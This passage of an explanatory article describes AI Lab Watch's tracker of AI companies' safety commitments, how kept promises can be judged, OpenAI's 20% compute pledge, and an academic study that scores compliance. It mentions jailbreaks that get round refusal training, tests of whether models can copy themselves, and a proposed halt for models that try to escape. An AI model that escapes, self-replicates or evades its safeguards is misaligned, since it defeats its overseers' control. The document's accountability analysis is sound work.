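# AI Lab Watch's tracker of AI companies' safety commitments

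## What the tracker is and which commitments it records

AI Lab Watch is a website about how frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI systems, handle those systems' dangers. One of its pages collects the companies' safety commitments, meaning public statements that a company will do something, such as test its models for dangerous abilities or pay outsiders who report flaws. A commitment differs from a plan, which a company may drop, and from a description of what the company does now. When the page appeared in 2024, the United States had no binding rules to make companies keep such promises, as Transformer noted in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Checking whether companies kept them was mostly left to whoever chose to do it.

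Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024 and announced its commitments page on 31 May. He had no funding or organisational backing, though a friend did most of the web development. In September 2025 he said the site was no longer maintained.

The site's centrepiece was a scorecard. Stein-Perlman listed things a company could do to make its AI safer and gave each company a percentage score on them. He revised the scores when he learned something new. According to *Questions for labs*, he raised Anthropic's from 45 to 48 after an employee there sent him corrections. In the AI Lab Watch post announcing the commitments page, he called it the best page in the site's resources section and said it plays no part in the scores. A company can therefore earn points for a practice it never promised. One related page covers the companies' policy advocacy, and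 another, announced in AI Lab Watch's *New page integrity*, collects cases where a company looked dishonest or broke its word.

The page begins with the commitments that several companies share. Stein-Perlman lists who signed and when each company joined, and he quotes the parts relevant to safety word for word. The exact wording matters because people often disagree about whether a company promised anything at all. In his list of questions to the companies, Stein-Perlman asked several of them whether they had ever committed to share models before release with the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. He suspected that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, or the news outlet Politico had imagined the commitment. He also asked Anthropic whether it still felt bound by earlier statements about not meaningfully advancing the frontier of AI, a point that had caused confusion when the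 company launched its model Claude 3.

### The White House commitments

The first entry on the page is a set of eight voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023. President Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete". Eight more companies signed that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple became the sixteenth signatory the following summer (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). The table lists these companies alongside the signatories of the later, more international Seoul commitments.

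| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu AI |
| Later signatories | September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability; July 2024: Apple | February 2025: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |

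The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the full text of the July 2023 commitments. It is a few pages long, and each item opens with a one-line promise followed by a paragraph that gives the substance.

The longest item is about red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it do harm or reveal dangerous abilities. Companies promise to do this with their own staff and outside experts for every major public release that the commitments cover. They promise to pay particular attention to five things: help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons; help with hacking; what happens when a model uses tools or controls physical systems; whether a model can copy itself; and harms to society such as bias. In the same item, they also promise to advance research on AI safety, including how models reach their decisions, and to publish their red-teaming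 and safety procedures.

In a separate item on publishing, a company promises a public report for each significant new model that covers the safety tests it ran, the results of adversarial testing, the model's important limitations and the model's effects on fairness and bias. The company may withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible.

On security, companies promise to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who steals them can run the model. Companies commit to giving access only to people who need the weights for their job, running a programme to detect insider threats, and storing and handling the weights in a secure environment. The promise covers only unreleased weights, so a company can still choose to publish its weights. Companies also promise bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who responsibly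 report weaknesses, including unsafe behaviour, or to include their AI systems in an existing bug bounty, a scheme that pays for reports of flaws.

The companies also committed to sharing information by setting up or joining a forum where they can agree on safety standards and warn one another, and governments, about new dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Five days after the July announcement, four of the seven signatories launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that Amazon, Meta and Inflection were missing from it, though they could still share information in a more ad hoc way.

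Companies also promise to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, through watermarks or provenance data that records which service made a file, and to build tools for checking whether a file came from their own systems. GovAI noted that the promise apparently doesn't cover text. It also excludes the default voices of AI assistants, on the reasoning that nobody mistakes them for a person.

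The remaining two commitments are less specific. One is to prioritise research on societal risks, including bias, privacy and the protection of children. The other, which almost any AI company could probably claim to meet, is to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and to support education and training.

The September signatories agreed to a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which rewords the clause limiting which models are covered and gives companies more discretion. Red-teamers need to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and companies share information in ways consistent with privacy law and their contracts. In both versions, the companies say they intend the commitments to last until regulation covers substantially the same issues. The administration presented them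 as a first step towards binding obligations.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and the UK government published them on 21 May 2024 as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Four more companies joined just before the next summit, in Paris, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). Ten companies have signed both the Seoul and the White House commitments. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the Seoul commitments.

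The signatories repeat the eight White House promises almost item by item as current best practice, which extended the American list to companies in France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. They add a promise to publish a safety policy by the Paris summit of February 2025. In it, each company has to state what level of risk from a model would be intolerable, how it will check whether a model is near that level, and how it will keep the risk below it. If it can't, it promises not to develop or deploy the model.

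By Stein-Perlman's count that month, about half of the companies met the deadline, and he thought the new policies were "all vague and weak". He argued that a safety policy needs thresholds beyond which a model might be dangerous, tests for whether a model has reached them, a planned response, and some way for others to hold the company to account. A company can appear to meet these requirements with vague or extremely high thresholds, unspecified tests, a response that amounts to "we will make it safe", and no accountability. A company with such a policy has promised little more than to deploy its AI safely, and Stein-Perlman judged that the new policies were basically like that.

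More companies published safety policies late, bringing the total to twelve by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the other eight signatories. Six had published no such policy: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

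### Why promise in public, and on what conditions

Stein-Perlman thinks that a company that finds a good safety measure should generally adopt it, announce it and, where relevant, show that it is following it. He writes in the AI Lab Watch announcement that publicity draws attention to the measure, makes the company more likely to follow through, lets the company take credit, and nudges other companies to do the same. He also wants companies to explain their plans for various situations, but to keep these explanations separate from binding commitments.

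Because people disagree about how dangerous AI is, a company may be reluctant to commit to burdensome measures against a danger that might never appear. Stein-Perlman suggests that the company instead commit now to what it will do if a particular warning sign appears. People who disagree about whether the sign will appear can still agree on the response. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example. The best models of 2024 probably could not greatly increase the number of people able to deploy catastrophic weapons, but nobody could be sure about later ones. If a later model could, training it to refuse dangerous requests might not be enough, because users find ways around such training (known as jailbreaks). A company can promise stronger safeguards for that situation without claiming that it has already arisen.

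His other kind of conditional promise deals with competition. Some measures would do a lot of good if every frontier company adopted them, but would seriously harm a company that adopted them alone, for little benefit. Stein-Perlman suggests that a company commit to such a measure on the condition that it gets assurance that all the others will adopt it too, and that it explain what would count as assurance. As an example, he later wanted companies to admit that none of them had secured its model weights against determined and sophisticated attackers, and to promise very strong security if all other developers were willing to do the same. Such assurance would be hard to get, because a company's security arrangements are among the things its rivals are least able to inspect.

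Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, has since told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A promise that takes effect only when competitors are also bound would address that worry. It would do less about pressure from the investors and computing providers who pay for large training runs. Model Republic also recounts a July 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that these backers will not tolerate safety commitments that interfere with returns. Companies would still face that pressure even if all their rivals signed the same promise. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety,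 had found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments.

### Promises that no company had made by May 2024

Stein-Perlman ended the announcement with examples of good commitments he had not found at any company. One was to stop deploying a model that has demonstrably tried to escape. Another was any concrete commitment on using external auditors, for instance to assess a model's risks before release. The third was to protect whistleblowers, in particular by promising never to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid criticising the company) or otherwise discourage people from publishing concerns, with an exception for trade secrets and dangerous information.

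The Seoul commitments, ten days old when Stein-Perlman wrote, are close to the escape promise but don't match it. Signatories said they would hold back a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and METR found that conditions for halting deployment are a common element of the published policies. But companies usually base their thresholds on what a model can do, while Stein-Perlman's promise applies once a model has tried to escape. A company could see a clumsy attempt fail and conclude that the model was well below every threshold.

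The practice of external auditing, at least, has changed. In May 2024, Stein-Perlman wrote in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that METR did not routinely see models before release, contrary to a common belief. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company later had outside groups assess GPT-5 for, among other things, deception, offensive hacking and the ability to work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI could change this practice without breaking a promise. Such testing also falls short of what Stein-Perlman requested in February 2025, which was an external auditor who would review a company's tests and safety policy and comment publicly on whether they were adequate.

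The change for whistleblowers has come at least partly through law. Protections under California's Senate Bill 53, a state law on frontier AI, began in 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, an informal reference site whose entries may lag behind events. The site also lists OpenAI as the only company with a full published whistleblowing policy, which OpenAI released after media pressure. Stein-Perlman had also sent the companies questions, including whether they could promise not to use non-disparagement agreements. He gave them a week to respond and received almost no replies, which he did not hold against them.

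## How to judge whether a commitment was kept

Stein-Perlman tended to judge separately whether a company kept the wording of a promise and whether it did what most people who heard the promise expected, since a company can do the first without the second. He doesn't seem to have published a procedure for this, so the order of steps here is reconstructed from how he handled particular cases.

1. Find the exact words the company agreed to, in the original document if possible.
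2. Check which companies signed that text and which models it covers. The part of a commitment that settles this is its scope clause.
3. Check whether the promise has fallen due and whether it is still in force.
4. Gather public evidence of what the company did, such as its reports on its models, the rules of its bug bounty, its answers to questions and accounts from its staff.
5. Give one verdict on the letter of the promise (what the words strictly require) and another on its spirit (what a reasonable listener took it to promise).
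6. Note what nobody outside the company can find out, and leave that part of the verdict open.

Some evidence exists only because someone asked the company for it. In December 2024, the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, emailed Amazon's press office to request a statement on the company's progress towards the White House commitments and a separate accord on elections. It gave Amazon about four weeks to reply and later published the email (Brennan Center, 2025). A reply can change a verdict, but silence is weaker evidence because a company may ignore a researcher for reasons unrelated to the commitment.

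Applying the method takes more judgment than the scoring in a later academic study, which rated companies on 30 indicators. Much of that judgment comes in the early steps, before anyone looks at what a company did.

### Which models the promises cover

The White House commitments have two versions, which cover different models. In the July 2023 version, promises about particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The companies gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The September 2023 clause, which the tracker quotes, requires only that a new model be more powerful than the best one its own maker has produced.

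The July clause binds the seven original signatories, including Meta and OpenAI. The September clause binds the eight companies that joined that month and presumably Apple. A reader who applies the tracker's clause to Meta is holding Meta to something it did not sign. OpenAI's version, at least, is easy to confirm, because the company posted the July text on its website, including the scope clause.

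If a company whose best model is well behind the leaders releases a better one that is still behind, the September clause requires it to red-team the new model and publish a report on it, but the July clause requires neither. The original signatories, who include the best-known frontier companies, therefore made the narrower promise. Neither clause covers a smaller, cheaper version of a model the company already has, even if far more people use it.

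It is also unclear what "current" means. If it refers to July 2023, the clause now excludes very little, since the leading companies' new models passed GPT-4 long ago. If it refers to the day a model comes out, the clause covers only a model that beats every other model, and a company that always stays slightly behind the leader never has to do anything under it. The named examples favour the 2023 reading, because a list of models that would be out of date within months is an odd way to define a standard that keeps changing. But a company could defend the other reading.

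The scope clause limits five of the eight commitments: those on red-teaming, securing model weights, bounties, watermarks and public reports. The promises to share information, prioritise research on societal risks and build AI for society's greatest challenges apply whatever models a company has.

### Whether the promises are due and still in force

The White House commitments have no deadlines, and the administration said the companies were making them immediately. The Seoul promise to publish a safety policy was due in February 2025, so anyone judging it could check then whether a policy existed. Promises that run over several years are harder to judge, because a company that has done little so far can still say it will catch up.

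Both White House texts also contain an expiry clause. The companies intend the commitments to end once regulations cover much the same issues, but they didn't specify whose regulations count, or whether the eight commitments end together or one at a time.

In 2026, the laws most likely to end the commitments are California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's AI Act. Both overlap with the commitments, for instance on assessing severe risks and publishing safety information, but neither covers all of them. One commitment is to work on the early detection of cancer, which a regulation is unlikely to require of a company. If the commitments can only lapse together, these laws don't end them.

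If the commitments lapse one at a time, a company could argue that the law has replaced, for example, its promise to publish safety reports. But the July text was an agreement with the US administration, which wrote in the same document that it would pursue bipartisan legislation. The signatories therefore probably had federal rules in mind. If so, a state law and a European one don't trigger the clause.

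Whether the White House commitments are still in force often makes little practical difference. If a law requires the same thing as a commitment, the company has to do it anyway. If the law leaves out something the company promised, the expiry clause doesn't release the company from that promise. But if a law deals with the same issue and demands less than the company promised, the company might claim that its promise has expired, and the commitments provide no way to settle the dispute. It is safest to conclude that the commitments are probably still in force.

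### What Stein-Perlman found in July 2024

A year after the first companies signed, Stein-Perlman told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but that the implementation was often weak. He also thought that companies had repeatedly failed to meet some of them. These findings describe what companies were doing in mid-2024, and their current practices would need to be checked separately.

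A company can comply only weakly with a commitment to red-team its models. Transformer recounted a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o through in a week. A whistleblower said that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. The companies never promised a minimum length of testing, so a hurried week can satisfy the wording of the commitment, though few people who heard it in 2023 would have expected that.

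Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy advocacy group, told Transformer that outsiders don't know the results of companies' red-teaming or exactly what they test for. When a company says it red-teamed a model thoroughly, outsiders can often confirm only that it said so. Chris Painter of METR concluded that the world would eventually need "external assessments with teeth". Others Transformer interviewed saw the commitments as a good first step, because companies could adopt them faster than legislatures could pass laws, and because policymakers could see possible rules tried out.

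### Bug bounties that leave out jailbreaks

A company can keep the bounty promise either by rewarding people who report weaknesses, "such as unsafe behaviors", or by adding its AI systems to a bug bounty it already runs. In July 2024, the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks or cases where someone gets a model to help with misuse. Stein-Perlman judged that they technically met the commitment. He told Transformer that the language was so vague that even a bounty that excludes many model issues "arguably complies".

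Because "or" joins the two halves of the promise, a company needs to meet only one. If it already pays for reports of flaws in its software, it can meet the second half by adding its AI products to the list. Unsafe behaviour is mentioned only in the first half, as an example of a weakness, and the companies never promised to pay for reports of every kind of weakness.

Someone who read the promise in 2023 would probably have understood its spirit to include rewarding people who showed that prompts could get a company's model to explain how to make a weapon. This kind of flaw is peculiar to AI, and ordinary bug bounties already covered the other kinds, so a scheme that excludes it leaves out most of what was new in the promise.

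Stein-Perlman was harsher on OpenAI, whose bounty excluded issues with its models altogether. Transformer listed this among the failures to meet commitments. But OpenAI differed from the other three only in degree, and it could have tried the same defence, that its bounty covered AI products even if it didn't cover how the models behaved. The defence is weaker for OpenAI because it is hard to say that a scheme includes an AI system when it excludes the model at its centre.

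A company can change its bounty rules at any time, so a verdict needs a date. For July 2024, a fair verdict would be that Google, Microsoft and Meta arguably kept the letter of the commitment, OpenAI probably did not, and all four missed its spirit.

### Testing whether a model can copy itself

The red-teaming promise includes testing for self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself. A model that could copy itself to other computers would be hard to shut down. Stein-Perlman found in July 2024 that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for this.

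A Meta spokesperson confirmed to Transformer that the company did not specifically test for self-replication. The spokesperson said Meta did assess whether its models could carry out cyber operations autonomously, an ability that could be considered a precursor to self-replication.

The companies had promised to give "significant attention" to self-replication when designing their red-teaming, but they had not promised to run a particular test. Testing for a precursor could count as attention, because a direct test adds little if a model lacks a skill it would need to copy itself. But this argument works only if the skill is necessary, and it fits Meta poorly because Meta has published the weights of many of its models. One of these models would not have to break in anywhere to get its own weights. It would need to download them, obtain a computer and set itself up there, and a test of hacking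 ability may be a poor measure of whether it could do those things.

Microsoft and Meta signed the July text, whose scope clause limits the promise to models more powerful than the industry frontier. It is far from clear that either company had released a model of its own more powerful than GPT-4 when Stein-Perlman made his assessment. If neither had, neither broke the promise as written, even if it did no testing.

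The September clause would have covered any model that outperformed its developer's previous best. But the same text requires attention to self-replication only where relevant, so the two companies could have argued that their models were too weak for it to be relevant. Each version allows a different defense, and anyone who combines the scope clause of one with the testing list of the other will find a breach that neither version supports.

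There is less evidence about Microsoft, because Transformer printed no reply from the company. Microsoft may have run a test without mentioning it, so we can't say whether it kept the testing commitment. An unmentioned test would raise the separate question of whether Microsoft kept the companies' promise to disclose their red-teaming procedures in public reports on the models covered. Meta, by its own account, did not run the specific test that a listener would have expected, and its substitute was only partly adequate.

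### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

On 5 July 2023, about two weeks before the White House announcement, OpenAI separately promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the following four years on working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI. The promise appeared in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced that the company was setting up a team called Superalignment to work on the problem.

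OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, though many people took this to mean a fifth of all its computing power. The promised amount stays the same however much more the company buys. When a reader called the commitment huge, Stein-Perlman replied in 2024 that outsiders didn't know how much compute it was, and that it might be quite little by 2027 because companies' use of compute was growing exponentially.

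The wording leaves even the fixed amount unclear. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, Kahn (2024) quoted a source familiar with the team's work who said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the reading matters. Suppose OpenAI had 100 machines in the year starting July 2023, and its fleet doubled each year, to 200, 400 and then 800. That makes 1,500 machine-years over four years.

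| Reading of the promise | Machine-years for safety over four years | Share of all compute over four years | Share in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever the company has (the common misreading) | 300 | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 machines, every year | 80 | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| 5% of the July 2023 machines, every year | 20 | 1.3% | 0.6% |

If the fleet tripled every year instead, the four-year shares under the two literal readings would fall to 2% and 0.5%. OpenAI could therefore meet the literal terms of its promise while using a very small share of its compute on the problem.

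Five US senators repeated the misreading in a letter of 22 July 2024, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024). They asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety over multiple years, and that it continued to uphold this commitment. The past tense kept the answer literally accurate, but Kwon didn't point out that the senators had misunderstood the promise. A syndicated story on NDTV then reported that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI's wording was close to the most misleading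 possible.

Kwon also wrote that the commitment had always been meant for safety work across the company, not just one team. Stein-Perlman called this "straightforward gaslighting". As far as he knew, everyone, including people at OpenAI, had understood the compute to be for the Superalignment team.

Stein-Perlman later corrected his reading. The opening of OpenAI's announcement closely ties the compute to the new team, but further down the company dedicated it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. Stein-Perlman accepted that OpenAI had promised the compute to the problem rather than the team. He still thought that some safety work, namely refining current products and dealing with near-term risks, would not count.

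The announcement supports him, describing the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and other risks. Kwon's phrase "AI safety" could also cover those existing efforts. If OpenAI counts them towards the 20%, it is meeting an easier commitment than the one it made.

The team got much less compute than it expected, whatever the promise required. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between reviews, but leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then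 disbanded the team, which had about 25 members.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about whether the trouble began before the board's failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 or got worse after it. But they agreed on the main point, Leike's public account fits theirs, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment. One reader of Stein-Perlman's site had heard OpenAI employees outside the team complain that it had too much compute. Both complaints could be true, because a small team could have a lot of compute for its size and still have far less than it was promised.

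These reports don't establish that OpenAI broke the letter of its promise. Fewer than eleven of the 48 months had passed when OpenAI disbanded the team, and other teams' work could count toward the promise. On the most lenient reading, OpenAI does not have to provide any of the compute until 2027. Stein-Perlman still concluded that the company had violated the spirit of the commitment by denying the team both compute and a plan for when it would get some. That seems right, because OpenAI had called the team its "chief basic research bet", and someone hearing that would hardly have expected the company to refuse the team's requests and close it within a year.

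Another 20% figure, published in August 2026, is easy to confuse with the promise. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that a new system for monitoring OpenAI's riskiest work adds about a fifth to the compute used by the work it covers. This figure covers only some of the company's work in 2026 and doesn't show how much of the compute secured by July 2023 went to superintelligence alignment. To settle whether it kept the letter of the promise when the four years end in July 2027, OpenAI would have to publish how much compute it had secured at the start, how much it used on the problem and which work it counted.

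## How an academic study scored the same commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers all eight White House commitments and all 16 companies that signed them, whereas Stein-Perlman examined a few promises and a few companies closely. Its four authors, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, posted the study in August 2025 and published it at an AI ethics conference that October. They cite the tracker's commitments page as earlier work but use a very different method from Stein-Perlman's.

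### Turning eight promises into 30 questions

The White House text rarely includes a threshold for how much of an action is enough, so Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text. Each commitment has between two and seven indicators. The study covered 16 companies, for a total of 480 judgments. A company earned one point for each indicator it met, and its score is the share of the 30 possible points it earned.

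A company earned a point if the researchers found one of its own public documents showing that it met the indicator. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and used only information gathered by 31 December 2024. They started with each company's main documents, such as technical reports and policies. Then they asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, a standard question about each company and indicator, and read the pages it linked to. For indicators about a particular model, they looked only at the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI and Llama 3.3 for Meta.

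The authors also wrote a criterion for each indicator, which they refined as they scored. Some criteria are lenient, because the authors gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Other criteria are strict, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand AI, which required a lasting programme on the technology's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but its description mentioned only a better understanding of what AI can do.

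Two of the authors independently scored every indicator, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, or 75.6%, and all four authors discussed the rest until they agreed on a score. The authors call the 75.6% rate substantial agreement. But two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, since there were two possible answers and about as many yeses as noes. The scorers therefore got only about halfway from guessing to perfect agreement. The authors attribute the disagreements to the ambiguous wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in companies' documents.

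The paper doesn't describe any stage at which companies could see or contest their scores. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an earlier version of which inspired the method, Stanford CRFM asks companies to submit reports on themselves, though only 30% of those it contacted agreed in 2025, down from 74% the year before. Wang and colleagues argue that companies control their own scores by choosing what to publish. But a company that had described its work on an obscure page could lose a point without a chance to mention the page. It could object afterwards, because Wang and colleagues released every score with the reasons for it.

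### An example: the security of model weights

Wang and colleagues split the commitment on model weights into three indicators, which the table shows with each company's results. The evidence has to concern the weights or, for insider threats, the company's models or AI services. General good practice in cloud security and limits on who can see data and code don't count.

| Company | Secure environment | Insider-threat programme | Limited access | Score |
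|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Palantir | By default | By default | By default | 100% |
| The other ten | No | No | No | 0% |

A "no" means that the study found no sufficient public evidence. Anthropic describes tools for managing access but does not specifically mention access to weights, so it missed that point. Cohere missed it too, because it limits access to its cloud infrastructure to employees who need it, and the study did not count infrastructure as weights. IBM and Nvidia sell relevant security services to clients but do not clearly disclose that they use them on their own models. The study found no evidence of an insider-threat programme at OpenAI. Its entry cites an article called *OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate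 its Own Employees*, but a press report could not earn the point under the study's rules.

The study's abstract gives an average score of 17% for the commitment to protect model weights and counts eleven companies at zero. The individual scores average 22.9%, with ten zeros. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which received full marks by default because, to the authors' knowledge, it doesn't develop frontier models. The abstract counts it at zero. Without Palantir, the average is 18%, so 17% is the better guide to how much companies disclosed about protecting their weights.

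Meta's zero also needs a caveat, because Meta was scored on Llama 3.3, whose weights it has published. It still had to protect the weights before release, but theft matters less when a company is about to publish them anyway.

### The results

The average score was 53.3%, or 256 of the 480 points. The 52% in the abstract on the conference's website seems to come from an earlier round of scoring. This table shows each company's overall score and its scores on two of the commitments.

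| Company | Overall | Model weights | Bounties |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 67% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 67% | 100% |
| Google | 77% | 33% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 67% | 100% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| Meta | 67% | 0% | 50% |
| IBM | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Salesforce | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Palantir | 47% | 100% (by default) | 0% |
| Cohere | 43% | 0% | 0% |
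| Scale AI | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Adobe | 37% | 0% | 50% |
| Inflection | 37% | 0% | 50% |
| Stability AI | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| Apple | 13% | 0% | 0% |

Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. It earned four points, for joining a forum, reporting what its models can do, and publishing research on safety and on privacy. It described red-teaming its models but did not say which risks the testing covered.

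Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the July companies ordinarily did. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4% and everyone else 40.7%. This is nearly the same finding, because the forum's six members at the time were all the July signatories except Inflection, which scored 37%. Membership also raised scores directly, since Wang and colleagues accepted it as evidence for two of the indicators on sharing information.

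Companies scored highest on watermarks and provenance data, averaging 92%. But half of them had no flagship model that makes sound or images, and the authors gave each of those companies all four points by default. The other companies still averaged 84%, so the default points don't fully explain the high score. The average for red-teaming was 35%, and only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for covering every risk the commitment lists. The average for bounties was 34%, which surprised the authors because a company that wants outsiders to report flaws has good reason to advertise its bounty.

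### How a bounty that excludes jailbreaks would score

The study scores the commitment on bug bounties with two indicators. A company gets one point for including AI systems in an existing bounty and another for setting up a separate bounty, contest or prize that rewards people for finding flaws and safety problems in its models. A company that adds its AI products to an existing bounty but refuses to pay for jailbreaks gets only the first point and scores 50%, as Google and Meta did.

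Stein-Perlman judged that Google and Meta technically met the commitment but left out important safety problems. The White House text lets a company either establish a bounty or expand an existing one, but the study awards a point for each, so a company that fully keeps the promise in one way still gets only 50%. Inflection, for example, got 50% for establishing a bounty. The half marks come from this scoring method, not from a compromise between the letter and the spirit of the commitment, so the same score can describe a bounty with a large gap in it or a company that did all it had promised.

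The two assessments contradict each other on OpenAI's bounty. Stein-Perlman told Transformer in July 2024 that it excluded issues with the company's models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points, stating that it had expanded the bounty to include such issues. They cite OpenAI's 2023 announcement of the bounty, which came more than a year before Stein-Perlman's assessment, so a rule change after his assessment can't explain the difference. If he was right, OpenAI should have missed at least the point for a bounty that covers its models. Losing that point would lower its overall score to 80%, the same as Anthropic's.

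The two assessments largely agree about testing whether models can copy themselves. Stein-Perlman criticised Microsoft and Meta for apparently not doing it, and neither got the study's point for covering all the listed risks. But that is only one point in 30, and a company can make up for it with a course for teachers or a partnership on child safety. A critic worried about models escaping human control would hardly consider either an adequate substitute.

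The study also applies the promises more broadly than they are worded, scoring every company on its flagship model even if the scope clause excludes that model. Microsoft's was Phi-4, a small model far from the industry frontier, so on a strict reading of the July text Microsoft owed no red-teaming or public report for it. Judging the letter and the spirit separately, as Stein-Perlman does, can account for this in a way that a single point per indicator cannot.

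### Why OpenAI got 83% from the study and 18% from AI Lab Watch

OpenAI scored 18% on AI Lab Watch's scorecard in September 2025. The scorecard measures what companies do about extreme risks, not whether they keep their commitments, so a company could keep all its promises to the White House and still score poorly.

The two scores cover partly different subjects, but this explains little of the gap between them. Eight of OpenAI's 25 points in the study are for watermarks, privacy, child protection, a partnership on cancer care and training for teachers, which have little to do with extreme risks. Without the nine indicators on watermarks, privacy, children and society's greatest challenges, OpenAI would have 17 points out of 21, still 81%.

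Most of the gap probably comes from Stein-Perlman's stricter standards. OpenAI got two of the study's three points for protecting model weights because it described a secure research environment and a system for controlling access. Stein-Perlman wants security that could stop determined and sophisticated attackers, and he thinks no company has it. The study also gives a point for publishing safety evaluations, whereas Stein-Perlman wants to know whether the evaluations show that a model is safe. When he announced the current scorecard in May 2025, he was also building a separate website to analyse companies' tests for dangerous capabilities, according to AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*. As far as he knew, almost nobody else was doing this.

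Stein-Perlman had redone the scorecard from scratch, so its percentages are not comparable with those from 2024, such as Anthropic's 48. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. A reader, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, asked why the site had so many numbers in that case. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing, and better than any existing substitute. The scorecard's numbers still reflect one person's view of what matters. The study's numbers are easier for someone else to check, but they also depend on choices, such as counting a course for teachers as much as an insider-threat programme.

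### Silence counts as failure

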